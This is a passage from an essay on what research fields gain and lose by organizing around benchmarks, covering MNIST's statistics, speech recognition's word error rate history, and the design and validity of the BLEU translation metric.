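# What a research field loses when it organizes around a benchmark

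## What a benchmark is and what its score can show

A research benchmark is a fixed task with shared data, a scoring rule and a public ranking of the methods that attempt it. Several fields, including speech recognition, machine translation, image recognition and protein structure prediction, have come to define progress as a higher place in such a ranking. Drug discovery uses a similar method, the screening test, which ranks chemicals by how strongly they act on a chosen target. Judging progress by benchmark rankings is nearly universal in machine learning, where researchers who propose a new method usually have to show that it beats the state of the art, meaning the best score reported so far.

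The gains from a benchmark are fairly easy to see. Rival groups can compare their results, and a newcomer with a good idea and no reputation can rise in the rankings. The losses are harder to see because they consist of work that nobody did. To judge them, we need to know what a score can show and what researchers would have done without the benchmark.

### Four parts, and a box of handwritten digits

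*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem that specifies what a system has to predict, separate data for training and evaluation, a metric that turns the system's outputs into a number, and a public leaderboard that ranks systems by that number. DARPA, the US defense research agency, made this arrangement normal in artificial intelligence starting in the late 1980s.

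One example of a benchmark is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits from the 1990s. The learning problem is to name the digit, from 0 to 9, in a small gray image. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, supplies 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The metric is the share of test digits that a system gets wrong. Error rates on its leaderboard run from 12.0% for a simple linear classifier down to 0.23% for a committee of 35 neural networks. The best systems have since reached about 0.13%, so researchers now regard the problem as solved.

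MNIST's digits came from NIST, the US standards agency, which had collected its training set from Census Bureau employees and its test set from high school students. The employees wrote far more neatly, so LeCun and his co-authors chose to draw half of MNIST's training set and half of its test set from each group. They also made sure that nobody's digits appeared in both sets. An MNIST score therefore measures how well a system reads digits written by this mix of employees and students.

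### From the test digits to digits in general

Nobody cares about those 10,000 images for their own sake. The hope is that a system's error on them estimates its error on other digits of the same kind, and Freiesleben and Zezulka set out exactly when this inference holds. The error on the test set is the empirical error:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|}\sum_{(x_i,\,y_i)\in D_e} \ell\big(f(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

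Here $f$ is the system, $D_e$ the evaluation data, $x_i$ an image and $y_i$ its correct label. For MNIST, $\ell$ equals 1 when the system's answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, so the formula just counts mistakes and divides by the number of digits. The quantity of real interest is the expected error, the average over everything the same source could ever produce:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\big[\ell(f(X),\,Y)\big]$$

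Suppose a system misreads 100 of the 10,000 digits, an empirical error of 1%. The test digits were chosen partly by chance, so the expected error may differ slightly. The usual 95% margin is $2\sqrt{\nu(1-\nu)/n}$, where $\nu$ is the empirical error and $n$ the number of test items, which here gives 0.2 percentage points. A system that misread one digit out of 100 would also have an empirical error of 1%, but its margin would be about 2 points, too wide for the score to be of much use.

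We can infer a system's expected error from its empirical error if the evaluation data are independent of the system, the test items are drawn independently from a single distribution, and there are enough items. Weaker versions of these conditions sometimes suffice.

Benchmarks put the most strain on the requirement that test data be independent of the system. MNIST used different writers for its training and test digits to guard against data leakage, the overlap between training and test data that inflates a score. Otherwise, a system could have scored higher because it had already seen a particular person's sevens. Reusing the test data undermines independence more subtly, through adaptive overfitting. If researchers try a hundred changes and keep those that lower the test error, some of those changes will have helped only by chance, improving the score without any gain in ability. Hardt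 and Recht (2021) point out in *Patterns, predictions, and actions* that reusing the test data appears to void the statistical guarantee that justified having it.

MNIST also does not fully meet the second condition. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, traced the digits to their writers and found that 48 Census employees wrote nearly half of the test set. Digits by the same writer resemble each other, so the test set is not 10,000 independent draws, although the employees' digits are tidy and account for few of the errors.

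### Why rankings outlast scores

Yadav and Bottou also measured how much damage reuse had done. The creators of MNIST had prepared 60,000 test digits but released only 10,000, probably because the computers of the time were slow. The other 50,000 were later lost. Yadav and Bottou reconstructed them from the NIST originals and retested a range of well-known methods on these digits, which no one had tuned a system against. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network (a neural network that scans an image with small repeated filters), had an error rate of 0.82% on the official test set and 1.08% on the recovered digits. Every method they report had an error rate between 8% and 43% higher on the recovered digits.

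The ranking of the methods barely changed. The best system on the old digits, with 0.24% error, was also the best on the recovered ones, with 0.32%. Two modern networks with nearly equal scores swapped places, as one would expect. Reuse of the old digits may not explain the whole increase in error. The error of k-nearest neighbors, a method with almost nothing to tune, also rose, from 2.95% to 3.19%, so the old digits may have been a slightly easier sample.

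They explain the stable order by the fact that all the systems are tested on the same digits, so digits that are hard for both of two systems cancel out when the two are compared. Say one system misreads 200 of the 10,000 digits and another misreads 170. Judged separately, the first has an error rate of 2%, plus or minus 0.5 points after allowing for 50 earlier experiments on the same test set, and the second's 1.7% falls inside that range. But if the first system fails on 40 digits that the second reads correctly, and the reverse happens on only 10, a digit-by-digit comparison shows that the second is better. That conclusion would hold at 95% confidence even if this were one of about 4,500 such comparisons.

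In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, machine-learning researcher Moritz Hardt argues that a benchmark's main contribution to science is the ranking of models, and that absolute scores do not carry over from one dataset to another. He warns that language models train on so much of the internet that nobody can be sure which of them have already seen the test questions, and a weaker model may rank higher because it trained on them. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that rankings are reliable among models trained on the same data, but that this does not justify ranking a model against people.

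### Further claims need further assumptions

So far the inference has stayed with data like the test data. People usually want more. Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general pattern as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured scores of a set of models, $I$ is the conclusion someone wants, and $A$ is whatever else has to be true for the conclusion to follow. They borrow the procedure from educational testing. A researcher names the intended conclusion, lists the assumptions it requires, gathers evidence for and against each, and then trims the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

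Extrapolation is the step to other datasets. It requires that performance hold up on related problems and other sources of data, and that scores on one metric be informative about scores on others. An MNIST score alone is no evidence that a system will cope with digits on Indian bank checks. Conceptualization is the step to the ability itself, and it leans more on argument than on data. The learning problem has to capture what matters in the task, the data have to represent its classes, and the metric has to reflect what doing the task well means. Every MNIST image contains exactly one digit, already cut out, resized and centered. Someone who reads a handwritten form must first work out where one digit stops and the next begins, and no MNIST score bears on that. (When they apply the scheme to ImageNet, the best-known image benchmark, claims about the order of systems come through in much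 better shape than claims about error rates.)

Low scores can be overinterpreted too. In 2017 the organizers of the Fragile Families Challenge asked research teams to predict how the lives of American 15-year-olds had turned out, using surveys that had followed their families since birth. The 160 submissions used most of the methods then available. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a caregiver had been laid off. These scores suggest that predictions from the data researchers usually have will be poor. A field that went further and concluded that life outcomes are unpredictable might well stop studying the question, but that conclusion assumes the dataset was large enough and contained the right variables. The challenge had only 4,242 families for 12,942 variables,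 and later interviews with 40 of the families turned up causes that the survey had never recorded, such as one girl's strong circle of support outside her immediate family.

### Flawed tests and overread ones

A score's construct is the ability or property it is supposed to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) introduced the idea to psychology. According to the chapter *Validity* in the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the American testing profession's rulebook, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score, so the phrase "the validity of the test" is a mistake.

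A test can still be flawed. It can measure less than its construct, like an anxiety questionnaire with questions only about heartbeat and sweating, or it can measure things unrelated to the construct. For example, a rounding error left MNIST's digits about half a pixel off center. Yadav and Bottou found that a system trained on properly centered images does substantially worse on the official test, so a system's score depends partly on whether its training images had the same error.

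People can also read too much into a score, even when the test is good. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) imagine an AI system that solves International Math Olympiad problems accurately. One person concludes that it can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, and another that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The same evidence supports the first claim far better than the second. Under the testing profession's rules, a user who interprets a score in a way the test's developer has not supported must supply the evidence for that interpretation.

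To assign blame when a field goes astray, we need to know whether its test was defective or people took a narrow score for a broad ability. A better test might have prevented the first problem but would have helped only a little with the second. Raji, Bender and colleagues think the second problem is widespread. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), they argue that no finite dataset can stand for something as open-ended as "language understanding", however carefully its makers choose the items.

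### Two kinds of loss

When researchers and funders let a benchmark score determine which questions and methods to work on, they are making what Freiesleben and Zezulka call a decision inference, which has its own conditions. One is that deciding by score must not have worse effects on the whole system than the alternatives would. They give the example of a school test that changes what teachers teach.

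A field that organizes around a benchmark can lose the questions that the benchmark's score doesn't reward researchers for answering. MNIST's error rate doesn't measure whether a system can tell when a digit is illegible, or whether it can learn from fifty examples instead of 60,000. Raji and colleagues write that chess drew AI researchers in the 1960s toward searching deep trees of possible moves, at the expense of other problems and approaches. They also cite the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who in 2012 mocked the crowds of researchers competing to classify irises and mushrooms with no visible benefit to botany or mycology.

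A field can also lose methods because they score badly at first. Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, illustrate this with performance curves for two methods, where A does better with little data and B does better with a lot. On a small benchmark A wins, so researchers work on A and build tools and training around it, and B may never get the data that would show its strength. A large benchmark favors B in the same way, and A is neglected. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *The Benchmark Lottery*, similarly argue that a single dominant benchmark favors methods that already suit its quirks. *Unsupervised Learning from Continuous Video in a Scalable Predictive Recurrent Network* (2016) criticizes the "harmful illusion" that an algorithm deserves no further study unless it beats the state of the art, but the paper is also promoting a new algorithm,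 so this is more an interested party's opinion than evidence.

### What would count as evidence

A benchmark can narrow a field without causing a real loss, since every choice of direction excludes something and most of the excluded options were probably bad. A real loss requires a question or method that was available at the time, that researchers dropped or ignored because of the score, and that later proved valuable. The chess example, as described above, meets only part of this standard, because it includes no neglected approach that later proved valuable.

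Most stories about a promising method abandoned because of a bad benchmark score get the cause wrong. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton have written that mainstream researchers "largely" forsook convolutional networks until 2012, but MNIST scores were not the reason. In LeCun and colleagues' own table of MNIST results, a convolutional network had the lowest error among the 1998 results, at 0.7%, and another led in 2003, at 0.4%.

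Timing complicates the last part. If a method proves its worth only after computers become a thousand times faster, the field may have lost very little by dropping it for twenty years. The test also unavoidably undercounts losses, because a good idea that was dropped and never revisited leaves no trace. A short list of proven losses is therefore a minimum.

Finally, a field organized around a benchmark should be compared with the same field before the benchmark, when reputation, fashion and promises often guided the work. Critics tend to compare it instead with an ideal in which curious people follow good questions wherever they lead. In 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system, and for years afterward funders had no good way of telling whether anyone was getting closer. Face recognition before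 1993 was not much better. According to NIST, only a few algorithms had results on a common set of images, so nobody could make an informed comparison between them. The US government then spent more than $6.5 million over five years on a shared test. Face recognition dropped some methods afterward, but before the test the field could not tell which ones it should drop.

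## Speech recognition and the word error rate

Speech recognition had the same trouble in the 1960s and lost most of its American funding as a result. In 1969 John Pierce, the Bell Labs executive who had supervised the invention of the transistor, published a letter titled "Whither Speech Recognition?" in the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He accused researchers of using glamour to attract gullible funders, and compared the appeal of their work to that of schemes for "turning water into gasoline, extracting gold from the sea, curing cancer".

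Pierce had a serious argument behind the insults. People do not hear every word distinctly, he wrote. They know roughly what a conversation is about and guess the rest, so a machine that could take down anything anyone said would need something close to a native speaker's intelligence and command of English. The recognizers of 1969 got about 95% of words right when the vocabulary was small and the speakers were few, and he saw no economically sound use for that. He also criticized the work as "an experience, not an experiment," because researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything for certain from them.

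Bell Labs stopped its own speech recognition research. According to Furui (2015), in *Whither Speech Recognition?*, an essay that borrows Pierce's title, work there resumed only some years later, when the researcher Itakura arrived on loan from the Japanese telephone company NTT. DARPA funded one more attempt, from 1972 to 1975. Otherwise, Pierce's criticism largely ended funders' interest until 1986, according to Koch and Peterson (2024) in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*. Mark Liberman, a linguist formerly at Bell Labs, thinks that by then no American agency could have funded a speech program without a strict test. If so, the realistic alternative to the benchmark was no program at all, and we should judge the benchmark's costs against that.

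### The first common task

In 1985 Allen Sears, who ran DARPA's speech program on a small budget, proposed a competition. Each team would transcribe recordings it had never heard, the team with the most words right would get the grant, and every team would have to explain its methods to the others. Researchers came to call this the common task, an arrangement in which an organizer sets one task, withholds the test data and scores every team the same way. It was a big change for DARPA. Koch and Peterson quote a history of the agency's AI spending in the 1980s, which describes program managers with little technical expertise judging projects by how confident or nervous the speakers looked.

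Sears laid the groundwork for the new approach, although Liberman credits Charles Wayne, a later program manager who had come from the National Security Agency and who ran the first competition in 1987. According to Baumann (1986), in *Speech Recognition*, the proceedings of a DARPA workshop held that February, Sears put David Pallett of the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) in charge of evaluation and data collection.

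Two systems competed in 1987. One, from Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon University, relied on rules that experts had written. A Carnegie Mellon group describes this kind of work in the 1986 proceedings. The researchers made a picture of each speech sound that their program had located, sorted the pictures into piles, studied the piles for features that distinguished the sounds, and then drew the boundaries between sounds with a graphics program. The other system, from the company BBN, used a hidden Markov model, which treats speech as a chain of hidden states. Each state tends to produce certain sounds and to lead to certain other states, and the model learns these probabilities from recordings. John Makhoul, who helped to build BBN's system, recalled that theory-minded linguists used to deride the approach as "dumb engineering".

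The Markov model won narrowly. In 1988 five more teams joined, and it won easily.

The 1987 result probably deserves less weight than it usually gets. In that spring's tests, BBN transcribed 25 sentences from each of four speakers, using a system already trained on those speakers' voices. About a month later, Carnegie Mellon reported results on a different 100 sentences, from ten speakers. A ranking is most trustworthy when every system is tested on the same items, as the MNIST digits showed, and these two systems were not. The 1988 result is better evidence, but the shift to Markov models was already under way by then. *Should recognizers have ears?* (Hermansky, 1998) dates their rise to the early 1980s, and the 1986 proceedings include papers on them from BBN and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory.

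The competitions settled the argument. Carnegie Mellon had built Dragon, one of the first Markov-model recognizers, in the 1970s, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (Huang, Baker and Reddy, 2014). But artificial intelligence experts doubted that anything so simple could represent meaning or grammar, and linguists knew that natural language is not a Markov process. Many of the field's experts therefore dismissed a good method for more than a decade before the benchmark. Carnegie Mellon accepted it within a few years of the benchmark's introduction, and its Sphinx-II, a Markov-model system, had the highest accuracy in DARPA's 1992 evaluation.

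One researcher complained that the tests were "like being in first grade again". But people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour, and some groups joined the tests without DARPA money. The organizers kept making the task harder, moving from sentences read aloud from a 1,000-word vocabulary to a 20,000-word vocabulary, and then to news broadcasts and telephone conversations.

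### How the word error rate works

DARPA's evaluations tracked progress by the word error rate. To calculate it, a program lines up the system's transcript with a correct one, using as few changes as possible, and counts three kinds of mistake: substitutions ($S$), deletions ($D$) and insertions ($I$). It then divides the total by $N$, the number of words in the correct transcript:

$$\text{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

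Suppose someone says the ten-word sentence "please send the red boat to the harbor before noon", and the system writes "oh please send the red coat to harbor before the noon". The system has replaced "boat" with "coat" (one substitution), dropped a "the" (one deletion), and added "oh" and another "the" (two insertions). Its word error rate is (1 + 1 + 2) / 10, or 40%.

The rate can pass 100% because a system can insert any number of words that nobody said, while $N$ stays fixed. A system that writes nothing scores exactly 100%, since every word is a deletion. The formula also treats all words alike, so putting "coat" for "boat" in the message above counts as one error, and so does losing "the", even though the first ruins the message and the second is harmless.

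An error rate means little without the conditions of the test. *Continuous speech recognition results of the BYBLOS system* (Kubala, Chow and colleagues, 1988) reports that BBN's system had a word error rate of 1.4% on DARPA's 1,000-word task. The researchers had trained the system on 28 minutes of speech from each of the eight test speakers. They measured the 1.4% rate with one of three artificial grammars, which limited the word sequences the system had to consider.

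### The case for higher error rates

By the mid-1990s some researchers thought that the field had become too attached to the word error rate. Bourlard (1995) argued in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates* that pursuing only what lowers the error rate often suppresses innovation. He described several lines of research that would probably raise it at first. One had raised it to 130%, when a blank transcript would score 100%, but he said that this work eventually led to an improvement. Bourlard, Hynek Hermansky and Nelson Morgan published a longer version of the paper in *Speech Communication* in 1996.

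Hermansky and Morgan (2003), in *Show What You Know*, restate the argument in a compact form. Let $P$ stand for all the choices that make up a recognizer, and let the error rate be some function of them, $F(P)$. Researchers change $P$ a little at a time and keep a change only if $F(P)$ falls. Eventually they arrive at a system $P^*$ that no small change improves, a local minimum. There may well be a better system $P'$ somewhere else, with

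$$F(P') < F(P^*)$$

but every gradual route to it starts by making the error rate worse.

Suppose a recognizer has an error rate of 10%. Someone replaces the part that turns sound into numbers, and the rate rises to 14%, because years of tuning have fitted every other part to the old numbers. Retuning the other parts might bring the rate down to 8%, but a researcher who has to show an improvement at each step will abandon the change before retuning them.

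Hermansky had seen this happen to methods modeled on human hearing. Markov-model recognizers worked best with inputs that were statistically independent and followed bell-shaped curves, and a simulation of the ear need not produce such inputs. Researchers would also put a new technique into a system finely tuned for an old one. He wrote that a complex recognizer can fail in so many ways that something usually goes wrong.

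An obvious weakness of the argument is that bad ideas raise the error rate too. Someone with a hopeless method can always say that its error rate will fall later, and the local-minimum picture gives a funder no way to judge which methods are worth supporting. The protesters also had a stake in the matter. Hermansky and Morgan later acknowledged that the 1996 paper had focused largely on approaches its three authors were proposing at the time.

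*Speech Communication* printed several replies in the same volume, including Flanagan's *Comments on 'Towards increasing speech recognition error rates'* (1996) and a comment under the same title by Mariani, Gauvain and Lamel (1996). Another came from Frederick Jelinek, formerly of IBM and a leading advocate of statistical recognition. Jelinek liked to say that airplanes don't flap their wings, meaning that a machine need not copy the ear. In his reply he conceded that airplanes "have wings nevertheless", and that researchers should try to build what they know about hearing and speech into their systems. Even the other camp therefore accepted the aim, and the remaining practical problem was who would support this work during the years when it raised the error rate.

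Hermansky and Morgan returned to the problem in 2003, this time to complain about what researchers published. They wrote that the hypothesis in a typical set of conference papers was almost always that "the performance of the system improves". As reviewers and editors, they had rarely even received a paper that reported a failure, so they suspected that authors were censoring themselves. Papers also tended to show an improvement up to its best point without showing where the technique broke down. Colleagues in the same laboratory heard about the failures, but everyone else had to rediscover them. Hermansky and Morgan proposed judging a paper by the importance of its question and the skill of the work, whichever way the error rate moved.

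They also wondered how the field would have developed if researchers had concentrated on spotting certain words while rejecting everything else, including other words and noises that are not speech. The field had set that problem aside, and from the start researchers had mostly built recognizers to pick the right word from a closed list. Nobody knows what the alternative would have looked like, and losses of this kind are usually hard to assess for that reason.

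### Neural networks as a test of the protest

Bourlard and Morgan did have a method that later proved its worth. Bourlard and Morgan, in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, describe recognizers that combine a Markov model with a neural network, an approach that dates from around 1990. A Markov model has to know how likely each hidden state $q$ is to produce a given slice of sound $x$. Most systems estimated this with a mixture of bell curves, also known as Gaussians. In the hybrid, a neural network looks at the sound and estimates the reverse, the probability that it came from each state, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

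$$\frac{p(x\mid q)}{p(x)} = \frac{P(q\mid x)}{P(q)}$$

The right-hand side is the network's estimate divided by how common the state is. Since $p(x)$ is the same for every state, the Markov model can use this ratio directly to compare states.

Gaussian systems nevertheless remained the state of the art until about 2010. Then researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft replaced the Gaussians with much deeper networks, the error rate fell sharply, and by about 2012 the hybrids had become dominant. On its face, this is the loss Bourlard had warned about, since a better method was delayed by twenty years because it did not have the lowest error rate at first.

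One part of the record strongly supports him. For some thirty years, researchers had changed how they represented sound in ways that helped Gaussian systems but discarded information. Morgan, Zhu and colleagues (2005) observe in *Pushing the Envelope—Aside* that the core acoustic step had stayed essentially the same for decades, with one set of numbers for each 20 to 30 milliseconds of sound. Once deep networks arrived, researchers returned to rawer descriptions of sound because the networks could find useful features in them. The old representation and the old model suited each other, so changing only one of them would probably have raised the error, as happens at a local minimum.

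But the delay had other causes, which look larger. At the pace Huang and colleagues give for Moore's law, a doubling of computation per dollar every 12 to 18 months, a researcher in 2010 could buy between ten thousand and a million times as much computing as in 1990. Morgan's group at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley was so short of computing power that it built its own machines. A talk by Ellis (1999) lists among its highlights a Ring Array Processor and a plug-in board with a custom chip. Training data had grown on a similar scale. BBN's 1988 system learned from less than four hours of speech in all, whereas the systems of the early 2010s learned from thousands of hours.

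In 2007 Andrew Ng and his students showed that graphics chips could greatly speed up the training of neural networks. Speech recognition switched to neural networks within about five years, around the time that they also won in image recognition. This timing also suggests that attachment to the word error rate was not the main obstacle, since we would otherwise expect a longer wait after the computers were ready. By then the metric helped neural networks, because they could beat the old systems on tests that everyone already accepted.

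The mainstream's years of tuning also helped the new networks, which learned to recognize "tied states", groups of similar sounds that share parameters. Earlier researchers had worked out these states for Markov models. Huang and colleagues consider the direct reuse of decades of such technology an advantage of the hybrids.

The metric probably caused a few years of the delay, and a lack of data and computing power caused most of it. The metric's share could be larger, since a field that had put serious money into neural networks in the 1990s might have found better ways to train them on the computers of the time. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reports that Chin-Hui Lee, another speech researcher, believes the field never adequately explored some of the paths it passed on its way to success. The hybrids only partly meet the standard set out for a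 real loss. They were available and later proved valuable, but researchers never quite dropped them, and Bourlard and Morgan's groups kept working on them throughout.

The protesters were also better at recognizing that the field was stuck than at finding a way forward. Hermansky (1997), in *Speculations on knowledge versus data in ASR*, agreed with Lee that collecting more data would not by itself make recognizers robust, and called for more reusable knowledge about speech. Some knowledge of hearing did enter everyday practice, but the systems that finally broke through relied mostly on bigger networks, more data and faster computers.

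### What the score left out

The government and industry sponsors of this research wanted recognizers that worked on their own recordings. Jack Godfrey, whose Switchboard collection of telephone conversations became a standard test, noticed that systems did much worse on the sponsors' tasks than in competitions. Colleagues named this difference Godfrey's gap. A rule of thumb among speech researchers was that errors were two to four times as high in real use as in an evaluation.

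The main cause is the assumption, familiar from MNIST, that the test data resemble the training data. The organizers of a competition can arrange this, but a sponsor cannot, because people will talk about new subjects next year and developers may never get access to private recordings. Funding agencies noticed the problem and paid for programs on adapting systems to new subjects and on "surprise" languages with little data, which counts in the common task's favor.

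Karen Spärck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, saw a more basic problem than mismatched data. In *Automatic language and information processing* (2001), she accepts that DARPA's evaluations had improved the technology a great deal, and that the word error rate is the right measure if the job is transcription. But outside dictation, she points out, transcription is only a step toward something else, such as finding a recording or answering a question. The evaluations relied on the unstated assumption that a better transcript makes the whole system better.

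Her examples show how this assumption can fail. Someone searching an archive of recordings needs the system to recognize the important words, and search engines usually ignore small words like "the". Once the transcripts are fairly good, the search method affects the results far more than the recognizer does. Likewise, a caller asking about flights may get an answer just as quickly from a system that mishears part of the question, if it asks sensible follow-up questions. For such tasks, the effort of removing the last few points of word error rate may be better spent elsewhere.

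*Implications of an Early Experiment in Speech Understanding* (1989), from Bell Labs, had made a similar point before the competitions took hold. It distinguishes transcribing speech from understanding it, meaning responding correctly to what the speaker wants, and describes the uses of pure transcription as rather artificial. DARPA's 1970s program had "understanding" in its name. DARPA's later evaluations included a spoken travel-information task, so the field never abandoned that goal, but people plotted the field's progress year after year by word error rate.

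Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues at Google made much the same case twenty years after Spärck Jones, in *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021). They note that the best systems had reached an error rate of 1.4% on Librispeech, a widely used benchmark made up of audiobooks. Audiobooks rarely need to be transcribed by machine, since the text already exists. Some systems with acceptable Librispeech scores produced repetitive nonsense when given an unfamiliar kind of recording. On Switchboard, a considerable share of the remaining errors were hesitations, filler words and the small noises that listeners make, which most users would not miss in a transcript.

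They also give cases where the system with the lower word error rate would be the wrong choice. A recognizer with an error rate of 1.6% that responds in 1.25 seconds may be more useful than one with 1.5% that takes 2.5 seconds. Similarly, one voicemail transcription system might have an error rate of 3% but get every phone number wrong, while another has 3.5% and almost never misses one. Anyone who wanted to return a call would choose the second system, even though it would rank lower on a leaderboard.

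## Machine translation and BLEU

Before he turned to speech, John Pierce chaired the committee behind the 1966 ALPAC report on machine translation. The report was so discouraging that American funding for the field largely ended. It also set out one of the earliest formal methods for judging machine translations, as Freitag, Foster and colleagues note in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). People rated each translation for how intelligible it was and how faithful it was to the original. Human ratings of this kind remained the standard until the early 2000s.

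Human evaluations of machine translation were slow and expensive. In 2002 Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM, with some DARPA funding, complained in *BLEU* that an evaluation could take months and that nobody could reuse the judges' work on the next version of a system. Developers who changed their systems every day needed to know quickly which changes had helped, and the group believed that many good ideas were stuck waiting for evaluation. They proposed an automatic score, the "bilingual evaluation understudy", to stand in for skilled judges "when there is need for quick or frequent evaluations".

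BLEU's designers modeled it on the word error rate used in speech recognition. That metric suits speech because a recording has one correct transcript, but a sentence usually has many good translations that differ in wording and word order. BLEU therefore allows several reference translations by different people, and it doesn't require matching words to appear in the same positions.

### How BLEU works

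BLEU counts how many of the $n$-grams (runs of $n$ words) in a system's output also occur in a reference translation, for $n$ from 1 to 4. The share of the output's $n$-grams that match is the $n$-gram precision.

Simple counting would be easy to cheat. If the reference is "the cat is on the mat" and the output is "the the the the the the the", all seven words of the output occur in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a word earns credit only as many times as it appears in a single reference. "The" appears twice, and the precision falls from 7/7 to 2/7. Over a whole test set, the clipped precision for runs of length $n$ is

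$$p_n = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-grams in the output, after clipping}}{\text{all } n\text{-grams in the output}}$$

A system could still cheat by writing very little. The output "of the" would have perfect precision against any reference that contains those two words in that order. BLEU deals with this through a brevity penalty, which depends on the length of the output, $c$, and the length of the reference, $r$:

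$$BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The final score multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Suppose the reference translation of a line on a drug label is "the patient should not take the drug with food". Here are the scores of three possible outputs.

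| Output | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $p_3$ | $p_4$ | $BP$ | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the patient should take the drug with food | 8/8 | 6/7 | 4/6 | 2/5 | 0.88 | 0.61 |
| the patient should not take the medicine with food | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 3/6 | 1 | 0.66 |
| patients must avoid taking this medicine with meals | 1/8 | 0/7 | 0/6 | 0/5 | 0.88 | 0 |

The top output reverses the label's instruction to the patient, and it scores 0.61. Replacing "drug" with "medicine" is harmless, but it lowers the score almost as much as dropping "not". The bottom output is a good translation, but it scores zero because the only word it shares with the reference is "with".

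Papineni and colleagues knew that BLEU could be badly wrong about a single sentence. They designed it for whole test sets, combining the matches from all sentences into one score, and argued that its mistakes cancel out when two systems are compared because they affect both. They also recommended using reference translations by several translators with different styles.

This answer is only partly satisfactory, because it depends on the mistakes falling on all systems alike. In a test set of 1,000 sentences built like the one on the drug label, a system that matches the reference except for dropping "not" from ten sentences would score 0.997. A system that gets every sentence right but always writes "medicine" would score 0.66. Averaging nearly hides the rare, dangerous error but doesn't reduce the penalty for a consistent difference in style.

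References by several translators would help with "medicine", but researchers mostly stopped using them. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) point out that the field's main competitions supplied just one reference. The IBM group had found that a single reference ranked systems in the same order as several did, but they drew it at random from four translators' work and warned against relying on one translator throughout.

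### Does BLEU agree with people?

The original evidence for BLEU looked very strong. The IBM group used BLEU to score translations of Chinese news by three commercial systems and two people, and asked 20 volunteers, none of them a professional translator, to rate a sample from 1 to 5. BLEU's correlation with the ratings was 0.99 for the ten volunteers who spoke only English and 0.96 for the ten native speakers of Chinese.

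Five data points are few, and these fell into two groups. The machines scored between 0.05 and 0.09 on BLEU, and the people scored 0.19 and 0.26. Any metric that could tell human translations from those of a 2002 machine would have correlated highly with human judgments. BLEU also put the three machines in the right order, even though two of them were close.

The best-known criticism of BLEU is Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn's 2006 paper, *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. They took a system's clumsy 18-token translation and calculated that its pieces could be arranged in at least 40,320 different orders without lowering its score. One of these versions begins "which will he was, when taken". They also noted that replacing "when" and "taken", which matched nothing in the references, with "black" and "helicopters" would not lower the score either.

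In NIST's 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. That entry was not fully automatic. English speakers who knew no Arabic had chosen among the machine's suggested phrases and edited the result. The other six entries were all statistical systems of the same type, and most had been tuned to raise their BLEU scores. Across all seven entries, BLEU explained 14% of the variation in human ratings of how much meaning each system had preserved. Without the partly human entry, it explained 87%. The comparison suggests that BLEU works reasonably well among similar systems and can fail badly when one system differs from the rest.

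Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, collected 284 correlations between BLEU and human judgments from 34 papers. Medicine also relies on stand-ins, called surrogate outcomes, such as the level of virus in an AIDS patient's blood, and Reiter borrowed a German health institute's cutoffs for trusting them. A correlation of 0.85 or more is high, and 0.70 to 0.85 is medium. Most correlations for whole translation systems were medium or high, but correlations were poor for individual texts and for programs that write text from data instead of translating it.

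Even for whole systems, BLEU's correlation with human judgments varied widely. WMT, now the Conference on Machine Translation, runs an annual common task on the pattern DARPA set for speech, and has people judge the entries. For English-to-German systems, the correlation was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013 and 0.22 in 2014. WMT changed the formula for the correlation in 2014, which may explain part of that year's drop but not the earlier swings. Reiter also found no study that had tested whether BLEU predicted outcomes for real users. He concluded that developers could use BLEU to weed out bad ideas, but that a paper should not rest its main claim on it.

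### Small differences

Researchers were using BLEU for that purpose, typically to claim an improvement of one or two points on a scale of 100. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) tested how much such a difference means by comparing 1,362 pairs of systems from WMT's 2019 results.

They first showed that outliers had inflated the correlations. If one system is very bad, people and metrics will both rank it last, and the correlation will be high even if they disagree about the rest. For English-to-German, BLEU's correlation was 0.97 with all 22 systems and 0.81 without the two outliers. For English-to-Kazakh, it fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

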